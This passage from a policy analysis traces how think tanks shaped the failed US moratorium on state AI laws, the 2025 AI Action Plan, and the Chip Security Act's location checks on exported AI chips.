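Several people claimed credit afterwards. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had urged Cruz to drop the provision, wrote "WE DID IT" in a post reported by The Dallas Express (2025). Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Trump said nothing specific about the moratorium, but this may have been because he wanted his budget bill to pass in any form. Grace Chong credited *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, with persuading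 Blackburn to abandon the deal.

The LessWrong post said that the decisive opposition had essentially nothing to do with the dangers its author worried about most, and it claimed no credit for people worried about AI catastrophes. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, on an effective altruism forum, noted that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Thierer blamed the defeat on Republican "animus" towards big technology companies. Blackburn's own explanation was that states should be free to protect "kids, creators and conservatives" until Congress passed laws to do so, which suggests that the family groups understood her better than the safety groups did.

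### Preemption since the vote

House leaders tried again in November 2025, when the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said they were considering adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI*). Opponents in Congress replied in *Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (2025) that the moratorium's supporters were trying to "quietly jam through" an idea the Senate had already rejected. The defence bill passed without the moratorium.

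Trump then signed an executive order in December that told federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. It exempted laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. Blackburn's objection over child safety had sunk the Senate deal, which is probably why the White House included the first exemption. Bloomberg reported that Andreessen Horowitz influenced the order, according to *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, which is hostile to the firm.

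An executive order can't repeal a state law. It can only direct agencies to use powers they already have, such as the power to sue a state. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By October 2026 the main test was a court case over Colorado's law.

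In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that again called for preemption, while Blackburn circulated a rival bill, which Thierer criticised. Obernolte had said in February that he hoped to pass a federal framework without another moratorium, but the draft he released in June with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined a framework with a moratorium. It would override state laws for three years and write several existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

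As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, already has a fallback he calls "reverse federalism", which means backing similar, milder laws in a few large states until they amount to a national standard.

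### The three questions

House Republicans would probably have tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025 without Thierer, because companies were asking for it and Guthrie and Obernolte already agreed with them. He more likely affected the form preemption took. Obernolte's task force had wanted to combine it with a federal standard, but the bill contained only a pause on state laws, which was the distinctive part of Thierer's proposal. Americans for Tax Reform and TechNet had suggested something similar, though, so the committee could have taken the idea from them. The ten-year term and the freeze on existing laws did not come from Thierer. He also had little effect on the timing, since Republicans needed a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule and this was the one available.

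The ten-year version would probably have failed in the Senate without think tanks, because governors and attorneys general opposed it and enough Republicans were uneasy. The compromise was less certain to fail. If nobody had explained the flaw in its exceptions before the vote, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and states that took the money would have faced a five-year pause. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis within hours of seeing the text, and the same criticism reached Blackburn the next day. Other lawyers could have spotted the problem, and the 130 organisations may have done so independently, but few could have done it much faster. Research may therefore have done more to defeat the moratorium than to create it.

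The timing of that criticism mattered because the Senate was already voting on amendments. A week later, the pause might have been law, and opponents would have needed a new act of Congress to end it early. Instead, supporters needed a new act to impose it, and 17 months later they still lack the votes.

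## Think tank submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, the White House published a national strategy called America's AI Action Plan. Officials had asked the public for ideas that February, and the plan contained proposals made by several think tanks and many other groups. The man who wrote most of the plan had recently worked at a think tank.

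### Ten thousand comments

In his first week back in office, President Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The White House science office published a request for comments on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD (2025), the federal coordination office that collected the comments, lists 10,068.

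Few of the public submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan contained policy ideas. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93% came from individuals, and more than nine in ten of those were very short and had little substance. Almost all individuals wrote about AI and copyright, often about the effect on artists.

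IFP counted 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 194 concerned export controls. Think tanks tended to write about security and export controls. Companies building frontier models focused on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and tended to avoid the evidence on AI's risks.

### What the plan contained

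The 28-page plan recommends more than 90 actions. Most concern building data centres faster, removing regulations, and getting businesses and agencies to use AI. IAPP's *AI in every home*, which compared organisations' comments with the final text, points out that such a plan has no force of law. The plan includes only steps that agencies could take with their existing powers and money.

Trump also signed three executive orders on data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. These orders do bind agencies, but none covered the plan's security measures.

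### Five actions that think tanks had proposed

The plan recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. IFP (2025) had asked the administration to give CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, "a clear national security mission". In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit research group, suggested restructuring or replacing the institute and adding classified tests. In its *Public Comment Response to RFI*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposed elevating the institute. But the institute already had a technical team, and the administration had decided in early June to keep it.

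The plan also called for a research programme on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it and would also study how to control AI systems and make them harder to trick. IFP had proposed a "grand challenge" on interpretability, as ambitious as the Human Genome Project and possibly run through defence agencies. IFP and the plan gave much the same reason, that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems nobody understands. IFP also wanted prizes and advance commitments to buy successful tools, which the plan doesn't include. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), the CNAS submission, asked more generally for research on reliability. The government was already paying for related work, including TrojAI, an intelligence research programme on sabotaged models that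 IAPS wanted to expand.

Location verification checks whether an exported chip is in the country it was licensed for. The plan told agencies to "explore" it. IAPS had asked for a trial registry of chips and a feasibility study of a method based on signal delays. IFP wanted to let companies in suspected smuggling hotspots import more chips if those chips had features such as geolocation. Congress was by then considering a bill to require location checks, but there was no federal programme to extend.

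These two requests were not independent. Onni Aarne of IAPS wrote a CNAS report on secure chips with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers in January 2024. By 2025 Fist was IFP's director of emerging technology policy, and Withers co-wrote CNAS's submission.

The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. CNAS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had both asked for stronger screening. The government had issued screening guidance in 2010, updated it in 2023 and added a framework under Biden's AI order. In May 2025, Trump ordered a revision of that framework. The plan would add enforcement, replacing a system in which suppliers simply declared that they complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) also criticized self-declaration,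 but not until July, when the plan was nearly finished.

The plan also promised a "lean and sustainable" operations capability for NAIRR, the shared computing resource that grew out of Stanford's campaign. IAPS had asked for continued funding for NAIRR. IFP wanted it to host American open-source models for free, which the plan does not mention. CSET had asked for more federal spending on AI research overall. So many organisations supported NAIRR that IFP listed it as a main theme under both basic science and infrastructure.

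Companies wanted some of these things too. Anthropic called for government testing of models in its submission, and technology companies were already contributing to NAIRR. Executives of several DNA suppliers signed the Foundation for American Innovation's letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They had a commercial reason to sign. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argued that under voluntary standards, careful suppliers pay for safety while others "go scot-free".

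| Action in the plan | Think tanks that asked | Earlier federal policy | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models | IFP, IAPS, NTI | A testing institute, since renamed | Under way |
| Research on interpretability | IFP; IAPS and CNAS in general terms | Related research programmes | Unclear |
| Explore location checks on chips | IAPS, IFP | None | A promise too vague to check |
| Enforce DNA screening | CNAS, NTI | Guidance since 2010 and a framework | Apparently not in force |
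| Run NAIRR | IAPS, IFP | A pilot since January 2024 | Done |

### Why matches mislead

Suppose that 300 ideas were in circulation and the plan adopted 90 of them. A submission listing 20 ideas at random would match the plan on six of them on average, because 20 × 90/300 = 6. It would have between four and eight matches about four times in five. If a hundred organisations submitted random lists, one or two would probably have 11 or more matches, and they would have the most impressive results to publicise.

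The figure of 300 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. If all 4,784 recommendations in IFP's database were different ideas, a random list of 20 would have fewer than one match with the plan on average, and six matches would be remarkable. But many of the recommendations repeat one another, and nobody has counted the distinct ideas.

The comparison with chance also depends on what counts as a match. The plan largely adopted three of IFP's 12 numbered recommendations, on evaluating models, interpretability and high-security data centres. It contains parts of three more, on sites for data centres, NAIRR and chip location, and leaves out the other six. At the 30% odds in the example, a random list of 12 would average 3.6 matches and would reach six or more about one time in nine. IFP therefore did slightly worse than chance if only the first three count, and better than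 chance if the partial matches count too.

The submissions weren't random, because the think tanks knew what kind of government they were writing to. IAPS wrote that it shared "the President's vision" of AI as an opportunity, and CNAS promised to strengthen "America's AI dominance", the administration's own phrase. Think tanks that choose proposals to suit the administration will match its plan more often than chance predicts, even if no official reads their submissions.

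IFP suggested that agencies adopt exemptions from environmental review that other agencies had already issued, and the plan includes the same instruction in almost the same terms. Here too, the similar wording doesn't settle whether IFP influenced the plan. A 2023 law had already made such adoptions possible, so anyone who knew the law could have suggested them. IFP's own analysis lists wider use of these exemptions as a common request.

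IAPP instead looked for trends across all the organisations' comments. It found that the plan reflected widespread requests for AI education, data centres and cooperation between government and companies. It attributed the plan's emphasis on export controls mainly to the administration's own priorities, because the plan went further on them than the comments did. This method is good at showing which common requests succeeded, but it would miss a single persuasive submission on a subject few others raised, the kind most likely to let a think tank make a difference.

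### Dean Ball's draft

The best evidence comes from Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047 while at the Mercatus Center. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Dean Woodley Ball* calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter". He spent about four months at the White House science office, which had 25 or 30 staff when he left. He described the work to a friend who works at IFP in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

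Ball says he "held the pen" for most of the process. When two agencies disagreed, he decided between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and delay, and used AI to predict officials' objections. White House colleagues saw the whole text about a month before publication.

Ball also says most of the research behind the plan was done before he joined the White House. By late April the draft was about 75% the same as the published version, and he spent the next two and a half months negotiating with agencies. IFP released its searchable database of the comments on 29 April, too late to shape most of the draft, although officials had been able to read the comments themselves since March.

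Some comments did help. Ball describes their usefulness as "heavy-tailed", meaning a small number were far more useful than the rest. He singles out specific, practical submissions on electricity for data centres, which taught him about a subject he didn't know well. Dairy farmers' groups gave him ideas he would never have had, but he didn't feel sure enough of any proposal to include a section on agriculture. Ball also called the public's comments "essential" in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post thanking people for their help. The interview is better evidence than the post, because it is more specific and a thank-you note has to be generous.

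Ball told Frazier and colleagues that White House staff sometimes have 20 minutes or an hour to decide a complicated question. They therefore have to arrive with ideas they have already worked out. A think tank has a better chance of influencing them in the years before their appointment than during a five-week comment period. Ball had published his own roadmap for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously in November 2024, and some of the plan's safety measures may have been his own ideas.

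IFP had access to Ball, but he still rejected part of its first recommendation. This was for "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could build huge data centres quickly, partly on federal land, in return for strict security. Ball knew the proposal well enough to explain why Fist favoured it. He objected to the emphasis on federal land because he didn't think land was the main bottleneck, and because a later government could write any conditions it liked into the leases. The plan still offers federal land but gives it little prominence. Ball's account of this is believable because he was explaining the refusal to a colleague of the people he had refused.

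Ball has an interest in presenting the plan as his own work, and other officials had months to change it. Nobody has published the drafts, so outsiders can't tell which passages he brought with him and which he added after reading a comment.

### What organisations claimed

IAPS made the clearest claim of credit. In reactions it published after the plan came out, Aarne wrote that the group had "championed" location verification and that he and a colleague had written the first full report on it the year before. The dates are consistent with his claim, since the report came out in April 2024. He didn't say that the report had persuaded anyone in the White House, and he acknowledged that the plan included only a promise to explore the idea.

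The same reactions contain a good deal of criticism. IAPS staff regretted the lack of transparency rules for American developers and repeated their March proposal for a council of experts to assess sudden AI threats. IAPS would have had little reason to publicise these defeats if it had mainly wanted to claim a victory.

### What the plan left out

Nearly all the individuals who commented were worried about copyright, but the plan does not mention it. IAPP lists two other common requests that failed, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The privacy law would have required an act of Congress, which was outside the plan's scope.

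That excuse doesn't account for every proposal the plan left out. IFP and CNAS both wanted to attract more foreign AI researchers, and several of IFP's proposals needed only new guidance from immigration officials, but the plan doesn't mention visas. It also omits CNAS's proposals for a President's Council on AI and regular talks with China about AI security, and IAPS's request for reports on Chinese cloud customers. The administration most likely disagreed with these ideas.

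The most important defeat was over Nvidia's H20 chip. IFP and IAPS both asked for a ban on selling it to China, but the administration agreed to lift its short-lived ban just before the plan came out. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and notes that in March no major technology company had asked for China to get leading American chips. The comments therefore gave no warning of one of the year's biggest decisions on AI. The plan still mentioned denying advanced computing to adversaries, which Aarne took as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

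### What agencies have done since

CAISI has gone ahead with testing and chose the contractor Signature Science to help examine models' chemical and biological abilities before release. The company linked the work to the plan. Progress was slower than CNAS wanted, and in November 2025 it wrote that the government was still "playing catch-up" with a handful of companies (CNAS, 2025). The June 2026 order on early access to models gave the National Security Agency a large part in testing their cyber abilities, a job the plan had given mainly to CAISI.

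NAIRR now has its operations centre. This was the easiest of the five to complete, because the pilot was already running.

The DNA screening rule has made less progress. In October 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still described screening as voluntary and asked for federal guidance, and the enforceable requirement does not appear to have taken effect since. It is unclear whether DARPA has started the interpretability programme in the form the plan described. The plan told agencies only to "explore" location checks, which they could do by holding a few meetings.

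Ball expected implementing the plan to be harder than writing it, and he left in August partly because he thought other people would be better at implementation. He said agencies act when an order sets a deadline or the president is about to give a speech on the subject. The plan itself set no deadline for any of the five actions and tied none of them to a speech.

### The three questions

The White House would have published an AI plan even without think tank submissions, because Trump had ordered one before asking for comments. The plan would probably also have included model testing, DNA screening and NAIRR, since all three continued existing work. Location checks are the action most likely to have depended on think tanks. They had no existing federal programme, and Ball says he isn't technical enough to judge whether they are feasible, so he probably got the idea from people who had studied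 it. Their earlier reports could have given him the idea without the March submissions.

Think tanks had more influence on the plan's content through Ball than through the comment process. A drafter from industry or the Pentagon might have left out interpretability or given it less space. The submissions probably improved some details, especially on electricity, but most made almost no difference individually, because Ball could usually have found the same idea in another submission or in his own notes.

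They had no visible effect on timing. The January order set a deadline of 180 days, and the White House met it.

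## Location checks on exported chips and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Action Plan, published that July, directed agencies only to explore such checks on exported AI chips. By early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach a weaker version of the bill to the annual defence bill. Think tank researchers had described the technique in 2024, but one of the bill's House sponsors was a physicist who had designed chips himself.

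### How many chips get through

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but a buyer in another country can resell them there. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty after illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Others charged in the same investigation had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented company's. Earlier that year Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips.

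Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who got caught. In a June 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At about $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved some 5,000 chips, less than 4% of that median. The range is wide because nobody counts chips once they leave the seller. The estimate also calls for some caution because Fist had been promoting a remedy for smuggling since 2024.

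Nvidia long argued there was no such smuggling and stopped only when the indictments came, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the Megaspeed scandal in November 2026 but returned by the end of the month. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, but he still did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any.

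### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a request containing a random number, signed so that the chip can tell the request is genuine. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, then sends back the signed number. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

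A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that. The owner can slow the reply down to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look nearer. (A radio link could carry the signal at 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.)

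Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in mainland China or Hainan, even on the cautious figure. The method is harder to use near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip would have to respond to a server there within 1.4 milliseconds to pass, and one elsewhere in northern Vietnam might fail even if it had not been moved.

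Smugglers could extract a chip's secret key and have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place, but this is difficult and they would have to do it for every chip. They could also keep the chip offline. The check then produces no location, so it is useful only if the government treats a missing response as a reason to investigate. Even a perfect check wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

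### From licences to location

The first proposals went much further than location checks. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* that AI chips carry operating licences that would expire unless renewed, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. They argued that leading chips already had much of the necessary security hardware.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two related designs the same month in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. In one, a chip would need a new licence after a certain amount of computing. In the other, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed set of other chips, so a buyer could not join thousands of them to train a frontier model. The paper responded to the Commerce Department's October 2023 request for public suggestions on technical ways to prevent that, so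 officials were already interested in controls built into chips before either paper came out.

In April 2024, Aarne and Asher Brass wrote an IAPS report that covered only location. They thought a firmware update could probably add the timing method to chips such as the H100. IAPS and the Institute for Progress then both recommended that the AI Action Plan include location features. The Institute for Progress proposed them as part of a trade that would let some buyers import more chips.

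Location checks were much easier to defend than expiring licences because they give the government information about where a chip is without letting it turn off a customer's data centre. A chip that somebody can switch off remotely is a target for hackers, and foreign buyers have good reason to avoid it. Nvidia made this argument in an August 2025 blog post against back doors and "kill switches", days after China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip.

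The bill Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Exporters would have to report evidence that chips had been diverted, and officials would study what other security features to add. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House version a week later.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed the bill's central requirement before approving it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the new text in a forum post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted. But the definition now includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and Commerce would choose which mechanism to require.

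| | CNAS and RAND papers, January 2024 | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chips need | Built-in limits, such as licences that expire | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion |
| Would site visits be enough? | No | Apparently not | Yes, if Commerce chose them |
| What happens to a smuggled chip | It stops working or can't join a large cluster | It answers from the wrong place or not at all | Someone may notice that it is missing |
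| Deadline | None | 180 days | One year |

The proposal therefore narrowed twice, first from controlling chips to locating them, and then to finding out somehow whether any were missing. Commerce could now carry out the act without using any of the technology the think tanks had described.

Rehman's main complaint is that periodic inspections give the owner time to move things, so inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed supports this. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company's staff, during inspections of its data centres, seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes". The inspections made Nvidia suspicious but didn't establish where the chips were, which a signed reply from each chip might have done.

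### Who advised the sponsors

No public account appears to identify the people who advised Cotton, Huizenga and Foster on the first draft. The think tank papers came out more than a year earlier, and the bill's original requirement closely matches the IAPS proposal. Like the researchers, its sponsors argued that the technology already existed. But location verification is a common term in computer security, so the match is not enough to show that anyone copied the proposal.

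Foster may not have needed much advice. He has a doctorate in physics and spent more than twenty years at Fermilab, the national particle physics laboratory near Chicago, where he designed integrated circuits. A few days before Cotton introduced the bill, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Those are the two main ideas in *Secure, Governable Chips*. He could have read it, or worked out both ideas himself. The same Reuters story quoted Fist, who explained that tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in, so think tank researchers were at least helping to make the public case.

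The only outside technical advice on record came from Nvidia. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. He said that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and had reacted to the tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

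The House select committee on China is another possible source. In April 2025, three weeks before Cotton's bill, it reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have built its AI with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States now restricted. The committee's chairman and senior Democrat then co-sponsored the House bill. The report probably best explains why legislators acted that spring, since DeepSeek had alarmed Washington far more than any paper on chip security. But the technique had already been in print for a year, so the report does not explain where it came from.

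Most of the American smuggling prosecutions came after the bill was introduced in May 2025. Those announced late that year can't have inspired it, but they made it harder to vote against. By March 2026 people had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and a committee member who opposed the bill would have had to explain what else to do about it.

### What Nvidia could do

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account suggests that Nvidia, the association's most important member, disagreed. He has a stake in the matter and is describing private conversations, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about them. But Nvidia's own software supports his account. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips and can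 indicate which country they are in. Reuters reported that it estimated location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, essentially the method that Brass and Aarne had described.

Foster and the association could both be right. It is much easier to make software that helps an honest customer keep track of its chips than a check that works when the owner tries to defeat it. The association also represents companies that may be less prepared than Nvidia. Still, "infeasible" became hard to defend once Huang told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help catch smugglers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

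Another objection applies to new restrictions in general. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) that sweeping limits could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and that targeted enforcement would be better. This is a stronger argument against sales bans than against location checks, which are a form of targeted enforcement. Location checks may even make bans less necessary, because a government that can find exported chips has less reason to block their export. The Institute for Progress had proposed its trade on that basis.

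Conservative groups also backed the Chip Security Act, though the right was not united. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued on the conservative site Townhall for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt, 2026). Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned for the act and two other chip bills.

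### Three bills in one package

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so legislators try to attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three chip bills, senators moved to add them to the defence bill. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

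The AI Overwatch Act is the most restrictive of the three. The negotiated version, as Faisal describes it, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing restricted machines in China to let companies service them with US permission.

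The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This suggests that the bill still includes the choice the House committee added in March. The package also combines the checks with a new sales ban, whereas the Institute for Progress had suggested the checks as a way to let trusted buyers import more.

The scandal over Huang broke in early November and changed the politics of limiting chip exports. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, spoke of "a developing consensus" on limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Reuters that the remaining hurdle was the White House, which would now find it politically damaging to side with Nvidia. But the scandal can't explain why the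 bills were in the package, because senators had moved to include them four months earlier. White House officials were already giving congressional staff feedback on export measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

The scandal more likely removed the last obstacles. On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this a "significant endorsement". Bloomberg, as relayed by Faisal, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

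As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, which both chambers would still have to pass and President Trump would have to sign. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill at a late stage. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

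### The three questions

Even without the think tanks, Congress would probably have considered a law against chip smuggling. DeepSeek's success, the China committee's report and the prosecutions all gave it reason to, and Foster had the expertise to suggest tracking on his own. But without published research, Cotton and Huizenga would have had less reason to believe that location checks worked, and they might have settled for more inspectors or higher penalties. The research therefore probably made a bill on location checks somewhat more likely.

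The think tanks' work had its largest effect on the content of the bill introduced in May 2025, which relied on a technique that Brass and Aarne had set out the year before. That effect has since shrunk. If the defence bill passes in its reported form, Commerce could choose inventories instead of location checks, and the think tanks' main contribution would be an option officials could ignore. The more ambitious idea of 2024 may still return. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

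The papers may have brought the original bill forward by some months, because its sponsors could respond to DeepSeek with a method that engineers had already examined. They had little effect on the timing in December 2026. Congress takes up the defence bill every year, and the Huang scandal made Nvidia's opposition much less persuasive just as negotiators were finishing it.
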